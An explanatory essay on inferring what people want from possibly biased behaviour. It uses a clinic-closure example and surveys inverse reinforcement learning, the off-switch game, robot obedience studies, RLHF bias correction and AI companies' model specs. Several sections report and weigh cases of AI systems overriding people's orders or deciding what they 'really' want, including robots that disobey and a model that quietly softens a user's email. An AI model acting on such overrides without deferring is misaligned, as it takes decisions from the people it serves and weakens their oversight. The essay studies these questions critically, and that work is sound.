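Even if the office knew exactly how a resident's planning goes wrong, it might still be unable to work out what she wants. Skalse and Abate (2025) proved this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* for people whose ranking of the options can reverse as time passes. Exponential discounting, in which each step of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value, is the only kind that never causes such reversals. Hyperbolic discounting causes them, as with the $100 and the $110.

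Skalse and Abate give the example of a customer deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. With the discount parameter k at 1, the customer counts the exercise at half its value when deciding whether to join, and the benefits at a third. The plan's total value is then −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so a naive customer joins. Once he is at the gym, he counts the exercise at its full −16 and the benefits at 15, for a total of −1, so he goes home. A sophisticated customer foresees this and never joins. A resolute customer joins and sticks to the original plan.

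A second naive customer has the same discount rate. She gets 1 from joining because she likes having signed up. She gets −1 from exercising and places no value on its benefits. She also joins and goes home. At the desk, each customer values joining 1 above leaving, and at the gym each values going home 1 above exercising. The softmax rule depends only on these differences, so the two customers behave identically at any value of β, including in how often they make mistakes. Yet without discounting, exercise would leave the first customer 14 better off and the second 1 worse off, so a reminder to exercise would help him but annoy her.

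Skalse and Abate show that this kind of ambiguity is nearly universal. In almost any environment where every sequence of choices ends, each reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in such a discounter but makes a different course of action best for someone who discounts exponentially at a given rate. The only exception is a rate that discounts the first step of delay by exactly as much as the discounter does. Even infinite data on the discounter's behaviour would not resolve the ambiguity. Evans and colleagues define a preference as what someone would value without discounting, so a discounter's behaviour may not reveal preferences in this sense. Evans and colleagues could draw conclusions about Alice because they had limited in advance what she might value and by how much.

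### How errors in the model spread

In practice, an office would have only a rough model of how residents plan. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model can make the inferred values either slightly wrong or very wrong.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. However closely the model matches a person's real behaviour, the inferred values can be badly wrong, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. Hong and colleagues constructed such a case by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see. Real people are unlikely to make errors in that pattern.

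The reassuring result depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the probability of an action changes smoothly as values change, and that an action that has become less likely as some value rises does not become more likely again as the value rises further. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the average error in the model, so halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the error in the values.

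Simulations with short-sighted and overconfident characters fitted this pattern, as did a test in which ten people played Lunar Lander, a computer game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. A model that assumed near-perfect piloting gave wrong estimates of where they were trying to land, and the estimates improved as the researchers made the model more like the players.

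These results are a reason to build better models of people, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the true values uniquely if the model were right. They also measure the model's error by comparing its predictions with the person's behaviour under the true values, which they could do in the game because they knew where the landing pad was. An office that does not know what residents want cannot calculate how wrong its model is. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their limit when the condition fails could make a disastrous inference without noticing.

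Errors can also come from sources other than psychology. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, notes that if a model omits part of someone's circumstances, the values it infers can wrongly include the effect of those circumstances. If the hospital bus stops running before a resident finishes work, a model without the timetable may infer that she dislikes the hospital.

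### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

People judge one another's motives every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. Once an observer accepts a few of them, other kinds of evidence become informative.

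One kind of evidence is behaviour in tasks where the goal is hardly in doubt. A parent taking a child with a broken arm to hospital wants to get there quickly. If parents in the district regularly choose the slower of two roads, they probably misjudge travel times, and they may also misjudge them when they think about the closure. The inference assumes they estimate journeys the same way in both cases.

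Knowing how someone reached a decision also helps. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand whose opponent, Bob, is betting very confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She makes the same move in both cases, even though her goals are opposite. An observer who knew whether she had been studying the cards or Bob's face could tell the two cases apart. Similarly, knowing whether a resident looked up the bus times before she objected would help the office.

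The theorem also covers the reasons residents give for their actions. Saying "I want the clinic to stay open" is also behaviour, and an indifferent planner can produce that sentence as easily as the march. Residents' stated reasons become evidence of their preferences when the office assumes that people usually know and say what they want.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses an assumption of this sort to separate a person's goal from her false belief. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so she prefers a route that goes left. A method that assumes she knows the grid will infer that she likes the left-hand edge. Marklund and Van Roy score each route by the rewards along it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. They prove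 that this recovers her goal if two conditions hold. A reward function must be able to represent her preferences over complete futures, and she must prefer one partial route to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which allows her to be wrong about the world but not to choose badly given what she believes.

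How a person reacts to new information can reveal more than a settled routine does, but it still may not expose a bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods that model human error assume a person's way of behaving stays fixed over time, whereas people learn. *From Observation to Intervention* considers someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose 80 per cent of a patient's hospital visits go well, but she registers only three in four of the good ones as good. She will behave exactly like an unbiased patient of a hospital where 60 per cent of visits go well. In simulations of this kind of bias, statistical classifiers given only the actions did no better than chance.

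Confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the better they expect an option to be, is easier to detect. After repeated failures, an unbiased person gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart reliably when the observer could dictate the choices. The same test cannot detect the bias of the patient who overlooks a quarter of her good visits, because she registers every bad visit correctly.

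The researchers do not recommend trying this on real people, because so many failures would frustrate users and destroy their trust. They also think that nobody should fabricate outcomes for this purpose. They warn that a person who persists may be right. For example, a resident who still trusts the clinic after a bad month may have had twenty good years with it.

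## How a model of bias changes what an objection counts for

An office that cannot tell from behaviour alone how residents think must still decide how much a protest should change its view of a planned closure. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule from three estimates: how confident it was beforehand that the closure would be good for residents, how likely a protest would be if the closure were bad for them, and how likely one would be if it were good. Attributing protests to bias raises the estimated chance of a protest against a good closure and does not change the other two estimates.

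### One protest, several estimates

Suppose the office starts out 80 per cent sure that the closure is good. It expects residents to protest against 90 per cent of bad closures and 10 per cent of good ones. Out of 100 such plans, residents would protest against 8 of the 80 good ones and 18 of the 20 bad ones. After a protest, the chance that the closure is good falls to 8 in 26, or about 31 per cent.

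Now the office adopts a model in which status quo bias makes residents protest against eight good closures in ten. They would then protest against 64 good closures and 18 bad ones, so the chance that this closure is good is 64 in 82, or 78 per cent. The same petition and march now lower the office's confidence by two percentage points. If residents protest against good and bad closures equally often, a protest carries no information about whether a closure is good.

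| Chance of a protest if the closure is good | Confidence after a protest | Confidence if nobody protests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 80% |

The right-hand column can be used to check whether the office believes its own model. If the office expects a protest whatever it does, silence isn't evidence about the plan either, so an office that would have taken a quiet consultation as strong public support cannot consistently dismiss protests as meaningless. If it puts the chance of protest against a good closure above 0.9, each protest makes it slightly more confident in the plan, which makes sense only if residents are more likely to object to good closures than to bad ones.

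In this example, the closure is more likely bad than good after a protest if the estimate is below 0.225, so the source of the estimate matters a great deal. The office cannot take it from the protest it is trying to interpret. It would be better to use records of earlier closures and find the share of those that worked out well for patients that drew protests. Someone other than the office should judge which ones worked out well, because an office that relied on its own forecasts would count every protest against a plan it liked as a protest against a good plan.

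### Fifty objections or one

Enough weak signals can together be decisive. Suppose the office asks residents one at a time, and each would object to a bad closure with probability 0.9 and to a good one with probability 0.8. The odds that the closure is bad start at 1 to 4, and each objection multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Ten objections multiply the odds by about 3.2, which lowers the office's confidence in the plan to about 55 per cent. Fifty multiply them by about 361, which lowers it to about 1 per cent.

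That calculation assumes that everyone the office asked objected. If 40 out of 50 did, each of the ten who did not object halves the odds that the closure is bad. Confidence in the plan then rises to 97 per cent, because 40 out of 50 is what the model predicts for a good closure. With these numbers, the responses count against the plan only if at least 43 of the 50 people object.

The calculation also assumes that residents' errors are independent, so that one mistaken objection to a good closure does not make the next more likely. At the other extreme, a single bias might affect either the whole town or nobody. Then the chance that everyone objects is 0.8 for a good closure and 0.9 for a bad one. The first objection lowers the office's confidence to 78 per cent, and the other forty-nine do not change it because the office could have predicted them from the first.

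The same assumption lies behind a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people can make correlated errors without influencing one another. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but they may still have heard the same witness or sat in the same hot room.

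Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed how shared evidence limits the reliability of large groups. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror draws the same natural conclusion. Adding jurors reduces the risk that the jury misreads the evidence, but not the risk that the evidence itself is misleading. As the jury grows, its chance of being right rises only toward the chance that the evidence points to the truth.

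*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is equivalent to, which covers cases between full independence and a single shared cause. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two voters, a thousand of them are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Very roughly, a thousand objections correlated to that degree would leave the office near the 55 per cent it reached with ten independent ones. According to *Odds Law*, a larger majority still gets closer to the truth, though more slowly, when the shared influence only adds noise, but no number of extra voters removes the risk that an influence will push most people into the same error.

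Objections can share a cause that isn't a bias. Residents may all have read the same wrong journey time in the local paper, or they may all stand to lose the same doctor. If the office suspects that attachment to the clinic explains the objections, it can ask people without that attachment, such as recent arrivals or ambulance crews from outside the district. If they object too, attachment is a weaker explanation. The office's own evidence deserves the same scrutiny, because a thousand runs of a forecast that uses one set of travel data all share any mistake in that data.

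### Acting, dropping the plan or asking first

After updating its confidence, the office still has to choose whether to let residents decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this choice using a robot that has a plan for a person but is unsure whether the person would benefit. The robot can carry out the plan, drop it, or ask first and abide by the answer.

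Suppose the robot believes its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, asking is worth 7, because only good plans go ahead. If the person judges correctly with probability p, asking is worth 7p − 3(1 − p), or 10p − 3. That exceeds 4 only when p is above 0.7, so asking is better than acting only if the person is more likely to be right than the robot thinks its plan is to be good.

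The threshold falls when a bad plan would do more harm than a good one would do good. If the possible loss is 20 instead of 10, acting is worth only 1, and asking is better than acting once the person is right more than about 54 per cent of the time.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula that allows for people judging good and bad plans with different accuracy. Suppose the residents of a biased town object to nine in ten bad closures but also to eight in ten good ones. With the original stakes, asking them is worth 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 10, or 1.1, while going ahead without asking is worth 4. If they objected to only one in ten good closures, asking would be worth 6.

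In this game, asking residents means letting them decide. An office can also hear residents out, treat what they say as evidence and make the decision itself. If the office interprets the answers correctly, listening in this way cannot lower the expected value of its decision, apart from the time and money it takes, because at worst the answers leave its choice unchanged. So the 70 per cent threshold is a condition for giving residents a veto, and an office would be misapplying it by using it to justify cancelling the consultation.

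How a decision-maker models people also affects whether it asks them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a robot treats a person's answer as a random event, asking is never better than the best of its other options. With the stakes above, asking someone who answers by tossing a coin is worth 2, compared with 4 for acting. A decision-maker that treats objections as pure noise therefore has no reason to ask people whether they object.

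Certainty has a similar effect. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a later version of the game and proves that a robot with no uncertainty about what a fallible person wants never gains by deferring to them. The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned someone's tastes from 30 imperfect comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes did. An office that reports one figure for the value of a closure, with no range, is in the same position as the robot that kept only its best estimate.

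Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants asks too often and produces less value for the person. They recommend that designers represent the robot's uncertainty accurately rather than maximize it.

### The toddler in the car

Sometimes asking would be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They point out that nobody should give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has little ability to judge whether something is wrong. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since what matters is the capacity to reason.

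Whether the clinic should close depends partly on how residents weigh a nearby doctor against better equipment further away, and they know far more about that than the office does. This makes the office unlike the car in the toddler example, which has a clear goal because the parents chose the destination.

Residents can also find faults that the office cannot. Campaigners in Troy strengthened the case for keeping the birth centre by counting the households without a car, which added a fact about access. A bias also affects some judgements more than others, so someone who overrates the clinic because it is familiar may still know exactly when the last bus leaves.

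Another difficulty is that the office estimates both its own certainty and the residents' competence. If it is overconfident in its forecast, more objections will look like mistakes. It will then lower its estimate of how well residents judge and become less willing to ask them. Breaking this circle would require evidence from outside the office.

The comparison works better when the question is narrow and urgent and everyone has the same goal. If a crowd is heading for a staircase that staff know is blocked, the staff have good reason to turn people back without a vote.

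### Orders that the model cannot explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. The robot has a list of features for each action, such as its cost and the travel time it causes, and uses a weight to represent how much the person cares about each feature. It estimates these weights from the orders and takes the action with the highest weighted total, even if the person has just ordered a different one.

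This robot never follows an order that no set of weights in its model could justify. Suppose an office built this way must choose between closing a clinic, keeping it open full-time and keeping it open part-time. If the part-time option falls exactly halfway between the other two on every feature, its total is always the average of their totals, so it can never beat both. The office would therefore never conclude that residents want a part-time clinic, even if they marched for one every week.

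The people making the demand might have a good reason. A clinic that opens two days a week may provide most of the reassurance of one that opens five, or it may keep a valued building in use. The office's features don't represent either reason, so the office can only attribute the demand to error.

Missing features cause the same problem in less extreme cases. When a person's orders reflect something the robot does not measure, it has to attribute them to the features it does measure or to mistakes. It therefore underestimates how rational the person is and overrules them too often. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features could serve the person worse than one that followed every order. Irrelevant extra features did less damage. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be at first, but it eventually did as well as a robot with the right features.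 An office unsure whether to include a town's attachment to a building should therefore include it and estimate its weight from the evidence.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to check whether its model is wrong. The robot chooses whatever weights make the person's orders most likely, with no prior expectations about what people want. If it has seen only one order, it should almost always agree with it, because some set of weights will usually justify that order. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period and calculates, for each order, what it would have done after seeing that order alone. If it would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

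An office could try something similar with past disputes by checking whether any reasonable weighting of the outcomes it had listed would have justified what residents demanded. If often none would, the office should suspect that its list is incomplete before suspecting the residents of bias. The check would not identify the missing outcome, though, and falling back on obedience is harder with a town than with one person, because residents may want different things.

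Other researchers have had robots learn less from input they can't explain. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot estimates how well its features explain a person's correction, and barely changes its behaviour if they explain it badly. This keeps it from drawing wrong conclusions from an irrelevant push. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the idea to a robot arm that people guide around household objects. When the robot's model includes a laptop, a demonstration of avoiding the laptop gets a high β and the robot infers the right preference. When nothing in the model explains a demonstration, the method is meant to give it a low β and leave the robot uncertain about the preference.

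This caution is sensible for a robot arm, but a planning office that did the same would learn least from the objections that could best reveal what it had left out. A low β here means that the model fits the objection badly, but the office could easily misread it as showing that the person is irrational. The 2018 paper describes its method as only a first step and acknowledges that ideally the robot would work out which feature it is missing and add it. The office can do this more simply by asking residents why they object.

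### The case for sometimes overriding people

Following every order has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues prove that when a person is not perfectly rational and the robot's model is right, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences does better than one that always obeys. The less reliable the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, although it also takes longer to learn what the person wants. They conclude that robots should in the long run decide intelligently when to obey, but should lean towards obedience while their models are imperfect.

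Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, makes the case for intelligent disobedience with the example of guide dogs, which learn to refuse an order to walk into traffic. A dog that obeyed would be a worse guide, because the handler certainly wants to stay alive and doesn't know about the car that the dog can see. The refusal therefore serves the handler's own goal, using information the handler lacks.

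Mirsky describes a procedure for deciding when a machine should refuse an instruction. The machine keeps a standing goal, such as the person's safety, and infers what the person wants now and how they plan to get it. If the plan conflicts with either aim, the machine can ask for clarification or suggest another plan, and it overrides the person only if necessary. For instance, a guide robot might detect that the turn its user has requested is safe but leads to a dangerous crossing further on. It can propose another route straight away, and the user still reaches the destination.

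The clinic fits this pattern in part. If residents want to reach a doctor quickly in an emergency, and the clinic cannot treat strokes, an ambulance should take a stroke patient past it to the hospital even if she asks to go to the clinic. But the dog overrides its handler only on how to reach a destination safely. Closing the clinic goes further, because residents and the office may disagree about what the health service should provide. Even where the office is right about the danger, Mirsky's procedure would have it propose alternatives before overriding anyone.

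### Using a bias to read an objection

If people's biases are real, ignoring them makes inferences about their preferences less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this effect with simulated characters who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways. They used simulations because experimenters do not know what real people want, and would have to assume something about their biases to find out. In the simulations, a computer used each character's behavior to assign probabilities to its possible preferences. Chan and colleagues scored the results by the probability assigned to the character's true preferences.

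When the computer treated a systematically biased character's mistakes as random, its conclusions could be worse than the probabilities it started with. In one example of this, a short-sighted character on an icy grid walks to a small reward nearby because a bigger one is too far away for it to consider. A computer that allows only for random mistakes infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the big one.

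The same thing can happen to the planning office. Suppose a good closure is worth +10 and a bad one −10, and the office starts out 80 per cent sure that this one is good. If it closes the clinic regardless of protests, it gains 6 on average. If residents actually protest against eight good closures in ten, but the office thinks they protest against only one in ten, it will cancel the closure whenever residents protest, and its average gain will be only 1.4.

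Chan and colleagues did not focus on the opposite mistake, in which a decision-maker sees a bias that is not there. In the clinic example, if residents protest against only one good closure in ten, an office that heeds them gains 7. An office that wrongly believes they protest against eight in ten closes the clinic anyway and gains 6. The difference is only 1 because the office was already confident, justifiably, that the closure was good. If it had started at 50 per cent, it would lose 4 by ignoring an unbiased town, but taking a biased town at its word would do as well as using the right model.

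To their surprise, Chan and colleagues also found that a computer given an accurate model of a character's bias could sometimes infer more from that character's behaviour than from a perfectly rational character's. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned well ahead merged into the same gap whether or not they cared much about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Among drivers who looked only a short way ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, and the others merged. The behaviour of the most short-sighted drivers provided about half the information needed to pick out the right set of preferences from four.

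In small random environments, this happened for every bias that Chan and colleagues tried except the one that included loss aversion. That bias is the closest to what an office would blame for a protest against a closure. A loss-averse character revealed no more than a rational one at any setting. Its behaviour could still be informative, but the result gives the office no reason to expect loss aversion to make a protest easier to interpret.

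The computer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit fully from it, but a rough model is often better than none. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a computer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed random noise. However, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove, like Hong and colleagues, that a slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. Their result concerns what can go wrong, while Chan and colleagues report what usually happened in small artificial worlds.

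With a good model of bias, the office can use what people say to estimate what they stand to lose. Suppose it has sound evidence that residents weigh any loss twice as heavily as they would on reflection. A woman says it would take a 40-minute cut in her usual waiting time to make up for the longer journey to the hospital. Correcting for the bias halves this to 20 minutes, which the office can weigh against the better care she would receive. If the office discards her objection instead, it counts her loss as zero, which would be correct only if the longer journey were no burden to her.

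## Language models that correct for their users' biases

Developers of language models also have to decide whether to adjust a doubtful judgement or discard it. Much of their training data consists of comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate program called a reward model learns from many of these choices to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people pick. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well. They call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

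The reward model usually uses the softmax rule, with the two answers' scores in place of the values of two actions. Developers normally use one β for every person and every question, which treats all mistakes as noise of the same strength. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter and three colleagues, sets β separately for each comparison.

### A judge for every comparison

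Horter and colleagues start from a famous puzzle about Linda, who is 31 and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If enough raters make this mistake, the reward model will learn it and pass it on to the language model.

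To prevent this, the researchers use another language model as a judge to estimate the probability, D, that the answer a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β to 1/(1 + e^(−k × (θ − D))). The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k determines how sharply β falls as D passes θ.

For the larger of their two datasets, the researchers set θ to 0.4 and k to 30. A comparison with a D of 0.2 then gets a β of almost 1, one with a D of 0.5 gets about 0.05, and one with a D of 0.6 gets about 0.0025. The paper calls this downweighting, but with these settings it is close to deletion, because a comparison with a β that low hardly affects the scores. If the woman who wanted a 40-minute cut in her waiting time were a rater here, the method would practically ignore her answer rather than halve her figure to 20.

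Deletion can still produce the right result if enough unbiased comparisons remain. Suppose three of four raters choose the feminist bank teller, and the judge gives each of their choices a D of 0.6 and the fourth rater's choice a D of 0.2. If the two answers start with equal scores, the three mistaken raters together have less than a hundredth of the fourth rater's influence.

The judge has to consider which answer the person chose. In a version that flagged only the questions likely to trigger a bias, the trained model answered 9.4 per cent of the smaller dataset's questions correctly, about the same as with no correction. A version that flagged only the choices reached 54.6 per cent. Someone with statistical training who answers the Linda puzzle correctly is an especially useful rater, but a correction based on the question alone discards their answer along with everyone else's. Considering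 the choice, however, makes a rater's influence depend on which answer they choose.

### Tests with known answers

The smaller dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, and its creators worked with a psychologist and a medical data expert. The larger has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the one a biased person would give. They simulated the raters with three comparisons favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer.

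On new questions from the larger dataset, the model trained with an adjustable β answered 67.6 per cent correctly, up from 42.4 per cent before this training. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Models trained on the same comparisons with a fixed β scored about 1.8 per cent because they had learned to give the biased answer almost every time. The advantage of an adjustable β persisted when the researchers changed the proportion of biased comparisons.

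| Biased comparisons for each correct one | Correct answers with a fixed β | Correct answers with an adjustable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller dataset, the model scored 49.2 per cent with an adjustable β, compared with 9 to 10 per cent with a fixed β. The adjustable model's gain of about 8 points over the untrained model could be due to chance, since the test had only 21 questions. Training on the larger dataset did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on a general test of truthfulness.

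These results depend on how accurately a judge model can tell which of two answers is more biased. For the smaller dataset, the researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which was right 98 per cent of the time. For the larger one, they used a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They checked it against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts for any bias it tended to get backwards. With this correction, it was right 82 per cent of the time.

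For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four biases its accuracy was below 55 per cent, close to guessing, and the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that even a useless judge did not make the results worse. However, the models used for comparison averaged only 1.8 per cent, so the results had little room to get worse. A developer who relied on the correction for a bias that the judge could not recognise would get a model about as biased as one with no correction.

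### The same method without an answer key

For the larger dataset, the researchers used the known answers to label choices as biased, tune θ and k, correct the judge and measure success. A planning office has no such answers for the clinic, so it would have to decide beforehand that "keep the clinic" is the biased choice. The method would then discount that choice and give full weight to the choices of people who agreed with the office. If three quarters of the town opposed the closure, the reward model would favor the other quarter's choice, as it is designed to do in the Linda problem.

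The office might let the judge decide which side is biased, but on the larger dataset the judge had to pick one of two answers as more biased and had no option to pick neither. Suppose it leans very slightly against the residents, giving a D of 0.55 to choices for the clinic and 0.45 to choices for the hospital. With the settings above, each choice for the hospital gets about 16 times the β of a choice for the clinic, so the hospital would win even against a three-to-one majority for the clinic. If the judge were undecided, both sides would get a β of about 0.05, so the dispute would have little influence compared with questions on which the judge was confident.

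Horter and colleagues acknowledge a moral dilemma about what it means to recover someone's true preference when it differs from the one the person expressed. They see a risk of paternalism in letting a language model determine the truth despite explicit feedback. They reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

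That reply works for the Linda puzzle, where a rule of probability gives the answer and the rater loses nothing by being overruled. The researchers are also right that people who rely on a language model are better off if it does not repeat the raters' mistakes. But the experiments show only that a mistake is common in a certain kind of question, not that a particular person has made it, and the version of the method that looked only at the kind of question failed. Attributing a mistake to an individual therefore depends on the judge, whose reliability varied from near perfect to near useless from one bias to another.

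Psychologists also disagree about what some of the experiments show. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that many people understand "probable" in the Linda puzzle in an everyday sense, such as "plausible", and give a sensible answer to the question as they understand it. The sunk cost fallacy, one of the eight biases in the smaller dataset, raises a similar problem. Someone who keeps funding a failing project only because of the money already spent is making a mistake. But a judge trained to spot that mistake might also flag a resident who says her grandparents paid for the hospital, even though she may mean that the town owes them something.

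The raters in these tests were simulated, so nobody could object to being overruled or explain a choice. A trial with real raters could show each person flagged the judge's reason and ask whether they wanted to change their answer. If most did want to change it, that would give some support to the judge's verdicts. Those who refused could explain why, and their explanations might reveal a value that the judge had mistaken for a bias.

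A language model that nobody has asked to look for bias may make the opposite mistake and assume that people are more rational than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions by several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of people's actual choices between gambles. The models expected people to follow the expected value more closely than they did. When the models inferred people's preferences from choices, they reached conclusions close to those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others are rational. These models are now old, and choosing between gambles is very different from politics. Still, the study suggests that when a model readily attributes objections to bias, the reason may be how a developer set up the task more than a general tendency of language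 models to think people irrational.

### Intentions and impulsive clicks

The same four researchers examined a related issue in *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* (2026). Horter and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, in some circumstances, people prefer a machine to act on the intention behind their words instead of the literal wording. This finding supports reading a request sensibly. If a resident asks a booking system for "the first appointment at the clinic" and the first one is at a time she has said she works, she presumably wants the first one she can attend. It gives much less support to overruling someone whose intention is clear. The residents who march to keep the clinic open do want it open, so a machine that closed it would go against both their words and their intentions.

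On social networks, the evidence that needs correcting is usually users' behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive side, which can keep them scrolling after the side that considers long-term value would have stopped. Suppose someone opens an app for 20 minutes, which is worth 10 to her, and then scrolls for another 40 minutes and loses sleep worth 12 to her. The extra scrolling triples her time on the app but leaves her 2 worse off than if she had never opened it. A platform that infers value from time will show her more of the same. Some changes to what a platform shows increase both the time people spend and the value they get, so the paper does not conclude that engagement is always bad.

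Later work looked for better evidence of users' considered preferences. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) proposed learning them from whether people return to a platform. Their model assumes that the effect of instant gratification on return visits fades quickly, while useful content makes people more likely to return over a longer period. They proved that a platform can separate the two influences under that assumption, and they tested the method on artificial data. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, but this one is doubtful for people with lasting habits, such as smokers who keep going back to buy cigarettes.

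Platforms can also ask users what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected for people with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and people did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it might also have strengthened echo chambers, where people mostly see views they share.

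All this research corrects impulsive behaviour in favour of what people want on reflection, but a protest can itself be evidence of what people want on reflection. Signing a petition takes a few seconds, but residents who give up an evening to speak at a public meeting have had time to think. The reason for discounting an impulsive late-night click therefore does not apply to their testimony, even though both may reflect a bias.

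### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies that train language models also publish rules for how the models should treat a user's wishes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 version of its rules, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. This could justify a lot of second-guessing, but the rules limit it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules as saying that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own and risks paternalism.

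One example in the rules is a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it. The model may point this out and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz summarizes the position as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the rules.

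Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. It asks Claude to look for the goals behind a request without reading too much into it, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks unwise, Claude can say so but should then do it the user's way. The constitution also asks Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude must still predict what the person would endorse, so it could still make the error that OpenAI's rules warn against.

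Declining a request differs from deciding what the person should have requested. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that machines can fail to comply in many ways. A model that openly refuses to write an angry email leaves the user free to write it, but one that quietly softens the wording has made the decision for the user, who may not find out.

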